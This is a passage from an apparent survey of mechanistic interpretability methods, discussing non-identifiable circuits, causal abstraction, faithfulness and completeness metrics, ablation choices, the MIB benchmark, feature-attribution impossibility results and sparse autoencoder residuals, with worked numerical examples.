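A second task, matching "is" or "are" to the subject of a sentence, gave a similar result. The connections specific to one band helped other bands 94–99% as much as they helped their own. The difference was significant after statistical correction in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 percentage points.

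Some of the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because whole circuits were not always interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the circuits for rarer words had more connections. This explanation is plausible, since the pattern reversed in four of the five models on the agreement task, where the circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

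They also swapped internal states between frequency bands, and in models of 160 million parameters or more the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time. But the swaps worked best late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in one model, where the state may already contain the answer. Such a swap shows that the model stores answers in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at them. ACDC could also have missed differences at particular word positions, or between features inside one component, because it keeps or removes a connection for the whole prompt. All five models are small by present standards and come from one family.

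There are three possible reasons for finding several circuits here: ACDC may be unstable, several minimal circuits may do the same job, or the model may contain several independent pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues have direct evidence for the first two, and consider their results consistent with the third but not proof of it. Calling something "the circuit for copying" therefore assumes there is only one, which the usual criterion does not guarantee. The number of separate mechanisms in the model is still unknown.

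### Matching any algorithm to any network

The swaps in the XOR experiment apply causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. Matching these changes requires a translation between the algorithm and the network, which researchers call an alignment map. The simplest map assigns each variable its own neurons. A linear map is more flexible because it lets a variable be a direction across many neurons. The definition of causal abstraction does not require either kind of map.

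In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a restriction, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the same task. Under five assumptions, any such algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, if the researcher swaps in only values that some input could have produced. The assumptions are that the possible inputs can be put in a list, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, that the network has enough parts in a suitable order, and that it performs the task correctly.

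The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves a different pattern of activity, that pattern identifies the input. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the pattern, calculate whatever variable the algorithm uses and write it in a separate slot. When the researcher changes the value in that slot, the map runs in reverse and picks a pattern from which the rest of the network produces the required output. The map carries out the algorithm, and the network only supplies the identifying patterns and the outputs.

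Sutter and colleagues show that training can find such maps in practice. Their task was to pick the right name to complete a sentence, like the one about Sara, Tom and the keys. Their algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a complicated map, it perfectly matched Pythia models whose weights were still random. It also matched small trained models that had never learned the task, a result that goes beyond the theorem. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complicated map was almost perfect at every stage of training. A linear map improved roughly in step with the model's skill and came close to perfect only at the end.

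Claims about where a network represents a variable also depend on the map. In a small network that compares pairs of inputs, the algorithm's variables were easy to find with linear maps in early layers but hard to find in the third layer. This difference disappeared with a more complicated map.

### Which restrictions solve the problem?

Most researchers already allow only linear maps, which blocks the theorem. But this restriction relies on an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for the result to support one explanation over its rivals, and that assumption may be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, but it describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that do. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for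 non-linear storage is already strong for some concepts, and recommend deciding case by case.

A researcher could instead allow any map but penalize complex ones. This requires deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it.

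The most promising restriction is to test the map on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained with one set of names and tested with another, alignment accuracy was low. A map that works like a lookup table would be expected to fail this way, because it has no entries for the new names. But their maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a map passes depends on how different the test cases must be from the training cases.

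The theorem shows a gap in the criterion, and closing it well requires knowing how networks store information. Researchers can agree to use linear maps, but whether a network stores its variables linearly doesn't depend on what they agree.

### The dispute over group composition

The disagreement about networks that learn group operations began with a gap in knowledge. Given two reshufflings *x* and *y*, such a network must output the single reshuffling x ⋆ y that has the same effect as doing both.

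Each way of reshuffling four objects at the corners of a tetrahedron corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron, which can be written as a matrix. Chughtai and colleagues claimed in 2023 that the network uses these matrices and in effect multiplies them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it instead uses cosets, which are families of reshufflings, such as all those that move object 1 to place 3.

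In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure in the weights that both research teams had overlooked. The network learns a finite set of vectors, like the corners of the tetrahedron, and the matrices only move these vectors onto one another. This connects the two accounts, because all the reshufflings that take one particular corner to another form a coset.

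It also shows how the network can find the right answer. For each candidate answer *z*, the network's score depends only on x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹, where x⁻¹ is the reshuffling that undoes *x*. This combination leaves every object in place exactly when *z* is correct. The network in effect subtracts a penalty each time a candidate pairs two different corners. The correct answer pairs each corner only with itself, so it avoids every penalty and has the best score. Wu and colleagues prove this for some types of matrix.

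Wu and colleagues then turned the explanation into a test that doesn't depend on intuition. For reshufflings of five objects there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 questions, and a computer can measure the network's accuracy by trying them all. If an explanation is right, a program should be able to use it to prove, in less time, that the accuracy is at least some figure. The proof has to allow for every difference between the real network and the idealised one, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee or saves no time. Their explanation made the proof three times faster than trying every question, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

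Wu and colleagues failed to find a proof based on the earlier accounts, but this does not show that none exists, and more than half of their own networks fell short of the 95% guarantee. They claim only a step towards unifying the two accounts. Still, the conflict eased because researchers learned more about the weights. Agreeing in 2024 on which algorithm to prefer would have ended the argument but left the shared structure undiscovered. Wu and colleagues also blame the conflict on the lack of rigorous evaluation, so the missing criterion contributed to it.

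### Living with more than one explanation

One response to non-identifiability is to accept all the equivalent explanations and report what they share. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the runs. This is reasonable for their copying circuits, which passed the transfer tests and still work when reduced to the connections that most runs share.

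The value of such a class depends on what it excludes. With unrestricted maps, the class contains every algorithm that solves the task, so belonging to it means nothing. By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on the second XOR network, only four had a perfect placement. Two of those four use the same neurons and differ only in whether high activity stands for a statement or for its negation. Passing a test that 52 other formulas failed is some evidence for an explanation, even if it is not the only one that passed.

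Another reply is to add criteria until one explanation remains. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. We learn something about the network from an added criterion if the rival explanations make different predictions about the network, as they do for the missing combination in the XOR table. Choosing the circuit with the fewest connections is only a convention. Readers need to know which kind of criterion the researcher used.

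The remaining reply is to drop the demand for uniqueness, as pluralists in the philosophy of science do for other reasons. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which this helped. The two sides wanted different things from an explanation. Makelov and colleagues had warned that dormant pathways can make patching give a false picture of the mechanism. Wu and colleagues (not the group that studied reshufflings) answered that the resulting explanations still let people predict and control the network.

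Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is used for. Removing any one of the 75 copying circuits reduced accuracy to at most 0.44%, so an engineer who only wants to disable copying can pick whichever is convenient. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats rare words differently can't pick just any circuit, because comparing one for rare words with one for common words would suggest two mechanisms. The transfer tests found no reliable evidence of a second mechanism.

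## Faithfulness to the network's own computation

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes, and plausibility is how well it convinces its reader. An explanation can pass a test and be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a lender's network refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but the lender tells her that she had too many late payments. She did have late payments, so she and the loan officer both believe the explanation. If deleting the late payments from her file does not change the network's score, the explanation was plausible but unfaithful.

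### The same outputs from a different computation

An explanation can predict all of a network's outputs and still be wrong about how the network computes them. Consider two programs that sum the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. One adds them one at a time, and the other computes *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Both print the same total for every *n*, such as 5,050 for *n* = 100. The explanation "it adds the numbers one at a time" therefore predicts every output of both programs, but it is false of the one that uses the formula.

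We can tell the two programs apart only by experimenting on their intermediate values. One program keeps a running total, which is 10 after the fourth step. If someone changes that total to 11, the program prints 5,051. The formula program has no running total, only the intermediate results 101 and 10,100, and adding 1 to the larger one makes it print 5,050.5.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the match in outputs behavioural faithfulness and the match in process explanatory faithfulness. By their definition, an explanation is explanatorily faithful over some range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer. This is strict, because most explanations in words give no values for any layer. The definition also doesn't specify how close the match must be or how to measure it. An exact match everywhere would be the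 complete faithfulness of the impossibility theorems.

The usual way to score a circuit falls between these two ideas, because the researcher intervenes inside the network but compares only outputs. A high score therefore shows that the circuit's parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but not what each part does.

### How researchers score a circuit

For example, a language model should complete "Sara and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Sara". The numbers below are invented.

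1. The researcher chooses the behaviour, a few hundred similar sentences and a measure *m*. A common measure is the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that the network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. For the full network the average is 3.5, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one.
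2. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and runs the same sentences again. The difference falls to 2.9.
3. The researcher ablates the circuit as well, to see how much of the difference survives with no circuit at all. The result is 0.5.
4. The researcher puts the result on a scale from the empty circuit to the full network.

The formula for the last step, in the version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, is

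f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where *C* is the circuit, *N* the full network and ∅ the empty circuit. Here it gives (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8. Some researchers leave out the baseline and simply divide 2.9 by 3.5, which gives 83%.

A score can also exceed 1. Networks often contain parts that work against the right answer, and a circuit that omits them may reach a difference of 4.1 and a score of 1.2. This circuit performs better than the network, but it is no more faithful than the one that scored 0.8, because both scores are 0.2 away from the network's own score of 1.

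### One circuit, many scores

Step 2 depends on what the researcher replaces the ablated activity with. Zero ablation inserts zeros, mean ablation inserts an average over many inputs, and resampled ablation inserts the activity from one other input. In the example, some parts outside the circuit carry the information that a name should come next, which is true of all the sentences. Zeros destroy that information, so the circuit has to supply it. An average over similar sentences preserves it and blurs only the information about which names appear. Resampling also preserves it but brings in names from another sentence.

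Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six such choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections and whether to ablate them at every word position. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices in the same way.

They then rescored the best-known circuit for choosing the right name, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference when they mean-ablated whole components at particular word positions. Ablating connections instead of components raised the score substantially. Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, as did ablating at every position. Some combinations scored above 100% and others below 0%. A negative score means that the circuit on its own gave the wrong name a higher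 logit than the right one. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the fairest test ablates connections, position by position. With mean ablation, the median score on that test was well over 100%.

A circuit for naming a famous player's sport shows why the choice of replacement activity matters. When Miller and colleagues replaced all of the model's activity with averages, it picked the right sport out of three about a third of the time, as guessing would. With resampling, its accuracy was zero because the inserted activity always came from a player of a different sport and carried the wrong answer. The circuit also scored zero under resampling. The researchers who found it were only trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so this result doesn't refute them.

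The choice of replacement can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights came from a hand-written program, so its algorithm was known. One connection carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input of a given length. The connection belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but can be left out under resampling, which replaces it with identical information. Three automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the true circuit because they used resampling, while the reference circuit assumed zero ablation. When the reference circuit assumed resampling too, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

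This second case reflects a decision the researcher has to make about whether working out positions is part of the task, rather than poor measurement. The choice of ablation therefore helps define both the behaviour explained and the test, two of the five parts of an adequacy standard.

### Metrics and averages

The measure of the output is another choice. The logit difference compares only two words. Suppose the full network gives "Sara" a probability of 60% and "Tom" 2%, while the circuit gives them 30% and 1%. The ratio is 30 to 1 both times, so the logit difference is unchanged and the circuit scores a perfect 1. But the probability of all other words has risen from 38% to 69%. KL divergence, which compares the whole set of probabilities, would register this:

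KL = Σ p log₂(p/q),

where *p* is the network's probability for each word and *q* the circuit's. It is zero when the two agree on every word and about 0.29 bits here, if the other words keep their relative proportions. Someone who wants to know how the model chooses between the names can ignore that figure. Someone who wants to know why it says "Sara" rather than "her" can't.

An average score can also hide failures on individual sentences. If the network's logit difference is 4 on two sentences and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the average score is perfect although the circuit matches the network on neither. Miller and colleagues found something like this in the GPT-2 circuit. The middle half of the scores for individual sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can arise when the full network barely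 prefers either name, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero.

The score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after dividing the circuit's difference by the network's. Suppose the network's differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives the mean of 75% and 200%, which is 137.5%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the GPT-2 circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

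These results concern small models and circuits from 2022 and 2023, but the two very different scores for Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits show that the problem persists.

### Explanations that survive the loss of the network

A quick way to detect an unfaithful explanation is to replace the trained weights with random numbers and produce the explanation again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a faithful explanation of it should look very different from an explanation of the trained network.

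Adebayo and colleagues applied this idea to saliency maps in 2018. They found that a class of methods popular at the time was insensitive to whether the model had been trained (as recounted in Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). If a saliency map outlines the bird in a photograph and an untrained network gives nearly the same map, the outline probably comes from the photograph, however convincing it looks.

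The test can count against an explanation but cannot confirm one, because an explanation that changes when the weights change depends on the network in some way but may still describe it wrongly. The test is also useful well beyond saliency maps, as Sutter and colleagues' experiment on untrained language models showed.

### An expected effect through a dormant pathway

Patching can also mislead, even though it intervenes on the network directly. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network with three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output. The hidden units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output only through h₃. The unit h₁ is disconnected, because it does not feed into the output. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero for every input.

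Now run the network on 1 and copy in activity from a run on 5.

| Activity copied from the run on 5 | h₁, h₂, h₃ afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂, each in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Only the sum of h₁ and h₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

In the last row, a researcher who suspects that the network stores *x* as the sum h₁ + h₂ raises that sum from 1 to 5 and keeps the difference between the two units fixed. This makes h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2, and the output changes to 5, as the hypothesis predicts. But the patch gets its information about *x* from h₁ and changes the output through h₂, which is never active in an ordinary run.

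Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction in the activations to behave like a chosen variable, here the order in which the two names appear. In an MLP layer, a block that processes each word position separately, patching along the trained direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, although patching the whole layer did not reduce it. When they took out the part of the direction that cannot affect anything later in the network, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream, the running sum to which every layer adds its output, reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 127.5% after a similar correction.

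Such false positives could easily arise, because the MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units but outputs only 768 numbers. At least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activity therefore have no effect on the rest of the model.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed the search method, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information across many units.

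Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that a genuine direction can fail the same check. They applied it to h₃ in the copying network. After removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, they patched along the remainder and got 1.8 instead of 5. They got 1.8 because their vector was shorter than one unit, whereas the definition of a patch in Makelov and colleagues' paper requires a length of exactly one. Rescaling the vector gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. But the suspicious sum of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because only one direction in this tiny network affects the output and the check always leaves that one. Without rescaling, the sum gives 2.6 and looks better than h₃. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the check cannot distinguish h₃ from the sum in the toy network. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

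They also dispute the size of the effect. The patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which they take as a failure to find any relevant structure. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference by moving a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, a trivial change. This is true, but GPT-2 usually prefers the right name by about 33 to 1, and removing 46.7% of a typical logit difference reduces those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size combined would change the prediction.

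The algebra is mostly undisputed. Makelov and colleagues accept that redrawing the axes in the copying network can turn the suspicious direction into the genuine one, but they say that doing so in a real transformer would require mixing an MLP layer with the residual stream. The disagreement is over whether an account of how the network works should include a route that carries nothing in ordinary runs. If faithfulness is about what the network computes on ordinary inputs, an explanation that includes this dormant route is unfaithful, however well the patch controls the output. Researchers can check for such a route by testing whether a patch pushes activity outside its ordinary range, as it did in GPT-2's MLP layer.

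### A benchmark that fixes the choices

If each study sets up its own evaluation, nobody can tell whether a new method is better or just had an easier test. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to prevent this. It has four tasks: choosing the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and school science questions. The language models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. Each input is paired with a fixed second input that supplies the replacement activity, so everyone uses the same ablation. The final scores come from a test set that entrants never see.

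MIB also separates two aims that earlier studies had mixed. Some researchers want the parts that help the model do the task, and others want every part that affects it, including those that do harm. Both scores avoid choosing one circuit size. They take the best circuit that a method finds with 0.1% of the network's connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to 100%, and plot its faithfulness *f* against its size *k*. The performance ratio is the area under this curve. The circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and a perfect score:

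CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk,

so zero is best, and a circuit that does better than the network loses points.

On GPT-2's name task, where lower scores are better, a random ranking of connections scores about 0.75 and the best methods score 0.02 or 0.03. On the harder science questions, the best score for Llama is 0.18, against 0.74 for a random ranking. The methods find real structure, but less of it on harder tasks. The best method on average, EAP-IG-inputs, estimates the effect of patching each connection without patching them one by one. Patching each connection in turn did well on GPT-2 but poorly on another small model, Qwen-2.5, where it scored 0.49. This may be because the effect of removing one connection doesn't predict the effect of removing many together, or because the slower method used fewer examples.

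The choice of ablation still has a large effect. On GPT-2's name task, the same simple method scored 0.03 when it searched with activity from the fixed partners and 0.29 with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the final test also uses the partners. A method that searched with averages may have solved a slightly different problem well.

For one test in MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to contain a particular circuit, so the right answer was known. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.71. The simple method scored 0.73 with the partners and 0.78 with averages, so the version with averages was better at finding the true circuit here, although it was much less faithful on GPT-2. These differences are small and come from one artificial model,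 but they are a reason not to treat a faithfulness score as a measure of whether the circuit is the right one.

The other half of MIB tests whether a method can find a named variable, such as the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, as in the XOR experiment. For this variable in Gemma-2, distributed alignment search scored 93% in its best layer, compared with 84% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 65% for a selection of sparse-autoencoder features. No method found convincing evidence that the models carry the one when they add two-digit numbers. The models may not carry the one, or they may store the carried digit in a form these methods cannot detect.

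Later entries improved on these results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects worked well for finding circuits, and non-linear methods brought substantial gains in locating variables. The gains for variables need more caution because Sutter and colleagues' objection applies to non-linear maps. MIB's hidden test set offers some protection, especially on the name task, where the test names do not appear in the public data.

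MIB sets no threshold, so it can rank two methods without establishing that either is good enough. It also weights all circuit sizes equally, from 0 to 100% of the connections, although people can only hope to understand small circuits. A method whose circuits failed completely with up to 1% of the connections but worked perfectly from 2% would lose less than 0.02 from its score. Mueller and colleagues concede that no choice of the metric *m* is perfect, because the metric and the partner inputs define the task. For instance, if the partner sentence replaces one name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name.

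### Which parts are fact and which are convention

Once researchers fix the inputs, the replacement activity, the metric and the order of averaging, a faithfulness score is a fact about the network. Anyone with the weights and the data can reproduce it, and it does not depend on whether researchers agree. Whether a program keeps a running total and whether a patch takes activity outside its ordinary range are also matters of fact.

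Some of the choices behind the score are determined by what the researcher claims. A claim about connections has to be tested by ablating connections, and a claim about particular word positions has to be tested at those positions. Other choices, such as whether to count recognising that a name comes next as part of the behaviour, depend on the purpose. A group can settle these by convention, as MIB does, but a different convention would often mean testing something different about the same network. The threshold is entirely a convention, since the weights don't determine whether 0.8 is high enough.

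Researchers can test how much a result depends on convention by scoring the circuit in several reasonable ways. If the circuit keeps about 80% of the behaviour under both mean and resampled ablation, and on nearly every input, people who disagree about the right ablation can still agree on how faithful it is. A circuit that scores 87% one way and below zero another has no single faithfulness score until someone specifies what it is supposed to do on its own.

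## Completeness and what an explanation leaves out

An explanation can be faithful in everything it includes and still leave out something that matters. The standard of completeness concerns such omissions, but researchers use the word for three properties. A circuit is complete if it includes every part of the network that matters to the behaviour. A feature attribution is complete if its scores add up to the network's output minus a baseline output, a narrower property called additive completeness. A description of a whole model is complete if it explains all of the model's activity.

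### A circuit with a spare

A lender's network might have two identical circuits, A and B, that each detect late payments, and refuse an applicant if either circuit is active. A researcher who finds A and ablates B gets the same decisions as before, so A has a perfect faithfulness score. But if the lender removed A to stop the network from using late payments, the network would still refuse the same applicants because of B. To expose the omission, the researcher has to remove the same parts from the explanation and the full network, then compare their decisions.

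| Parts removed | Does the full network refuse? | Does the explanation (A alone) refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| A | Yes | No |

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, turned an example like this into a general test. Let *F* be the average logit difference, *M* the full network, *C* the circuit and *K* any set of parts in the circuit. The incompleteness score for *K* is

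|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|,

and a circuit is complete only if this score is small for every possible *K*. When *K* is empty, the score is just the gap in faithfulness.

Redundancy also complicates the search for unnecessary parts. Removing only A, or only B, from the lender's network changes nothing, so a researcher who tested each part separately would discard both. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part as necessary if removing it matters after some other set of parts has been removed. Removing A after B destroys the behaviour, so A counts as necessary.

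### The backup heads in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues developed these tests for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict the right name in sentences such as "Sara and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to". Across 100,000 similar sentences, the model's average logit difference was 3.56, and it ranked the right name above the other 99.3% of the time. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and most of them contribute to a three-step algorithm.

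1. Duplicate-token heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice and pass on the position of its first occurrence. Induction heads provide the same information by another route.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, Tom) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Sara", and copy it to the output.

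Two other heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which counteracts the name movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To check for redundancy, Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of the eight had behaved much like name movers, but two had mainly copied the subject, which is the wrong name. They suspect the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

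| Criterion | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Run the circuit alone | Within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, or 87% |
| Completeness | Remove random sets of heads, or a whole class | Small gaps between circuit and model |
| Completeness | Search for the most damaging sets | Gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of 3.56 |
| Minimality | Remove each head after a suitable set of others | Every head changes the result by at least 1% |

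Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. A greedy search found the damaging sets by adding one head at a time, always choosing the one that widened the gap most. These sets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious meaning, so the cause of the large gaps is unknown.

A comparison with a simpler circuit shows why faithfulness could not replace this test. The simpler circuit had no backup heads or heads that work against the answer, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, making it at least as faithful as the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads easily showed that it was less complete. But the greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large gaps in both circuits and so could not show which was the better explanation.

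A circuit that passed every test would still be complete only for the kinds of components and inputs the researchers had considered. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place throughout, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. They also built their sentences from 15 templates. When they added a sentence repeating the correct name, such as "Sara had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated the subject instead. When "Sara" was repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to its second occurrence, which the original account doesn't cover.

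*Position* lists circuit completeness among the identification assumptions that researchers leave unstated, and criticises Wang and colleagues for not saying whether their circuit covers every causal pathway. This seems a little harsh, since their greedy search tested something close to that assumption and they reported that the circuit failed the test. The criticism applies better to papers that offer a good score as proof of a mechanism. Of ten well-known papers that *Position* audits, five used a score such as faithfulness or completeness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed. The papers were hand-picked, so they don't show how common the practice is.

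### Scores that add up

A feature attribution can be perfectly complete in the additive sense and still omit what an applicant wants to know. If φⱼ is the score of feature *j*, additive completeness requires

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₚ = f(x) − (average of f over the baseline).

The baseline may be one reference input, such as all zeros, or a set of training data. The applicant's feature scores of −0.30, −0.15 and +0.05 add up to −0.40, so the network's output for her must be 0.40 below the baseline output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used attribution methods, both guarantee that the scores add up to this difference.

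Suppose a model has only one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. One such model is *f*(x) = x. Another, *g*, rises as 4x until x = 0.5 and then falls as 3 − 2x.

| Input | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 (the applicant) | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Additive completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 − 0 = 1 for both models. But their slopes at 1 are +1 and −2, so raising the feature a little helps the applicant under *f* and hurts her under *g*. She cannot tell from the score which model she faces.

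Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both additively complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Suppose someone sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases near the applicant. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity the lowest over all the falling ones. Then

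specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin meets this limit, with 0.5 for both. A rule that is right at least 80% of the time for every falling model must be right at most 20% of the time for some rising one. As in the example, the proof keeps a model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. This produces a rising model and a falling model with identical scores.

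The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the baseline includes some cases outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes the bent functions. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and the score and the baseline together reveal a linear model's slope.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks could behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three sets of images. They trained ten networks per dataset and computed scores for 20 cases each. They changed individual features by up to 10% of their range to see whether the output rose or fell and whether it was sensitive to the feature. In almost every experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these effects. Simpler local methods, including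 LIME and the plain slope, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The mistake lies in reading SHAP's scores as predictions of what would happen if a feature changed, rather than in how SHAP calculates them. The scores divide the difference between the model's outputs for the applicant and the baseline among her features. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that treated scores near zero as evidence that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. But a function that rises from 0 and falls back to 0 at the applicant's value also gives a score of zero, even though the output is changing steeply there.

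Their remedy is to define the question and put it to the model directly. To find out whether a feature affects the output, a researcher tries random values of it near the applicant's own and reports an effect if any of them moves the output enough. If the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*, this test never raises a false alarm, and *n* tries detect a real effect with a probability of at least

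1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where δ is the range tried and ε is the smallest change in output that counts. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five tries are enough for 92%. The cost rises exponentially when several features can vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for over 90%. A lender with three features can easily afford this, but nobody can search all the pixels of a photograph this way.

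### Activity that no feature accounts for

An explanation of a whole model is complete to the extent that it covers the model's activity. The features of a sparse autoencoder approximate the activity *h* as *Dz*, leaving a remainder, *h* − *Dz*. Researchers often report the share of the variance in *h* that the features explain, which was 99.96% for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this figure is misleading because nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. Suppose the activity has 1,000 units of variance, of which 999 lie along one direction. An autoencoder that reproduces that direction exactly, and two-thirds of the remaining unit, explains 99.97% of the total but misses a third of the variance outside that direction. The autoencoders for Qwen left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained,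 and the standard autoencoders for the other models left at least 12%. They still did better than principal component analysis, an older method, with the same number of components.

Circuits made of these features have the same gap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the remainder back at each layer and holds it fixed, so the network gives its original outputs. On the paper's test prompts, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22. Such a circuit can therefore look faithful while about half of the variance at a late layer is in a term that nobody has explained. Variance is only a rough guide to importance, so the unexplained half could matter more or less to the output than its size suggests.

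Larger autoencoders leave less of a network's activity unexplained, but they may never explain all of it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict the unexplained part from the original activity with a linear formula in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The formula accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the unexplained part, depending on the autoencoder. As autoencoders for the middle layers of Gemma 2 grew, the part that the formula missed stayed about the same size, provided the number of active features didn't change. If this trend continues, larger autoencoders will keep finding missing features, but their error will not fall below a certain level.

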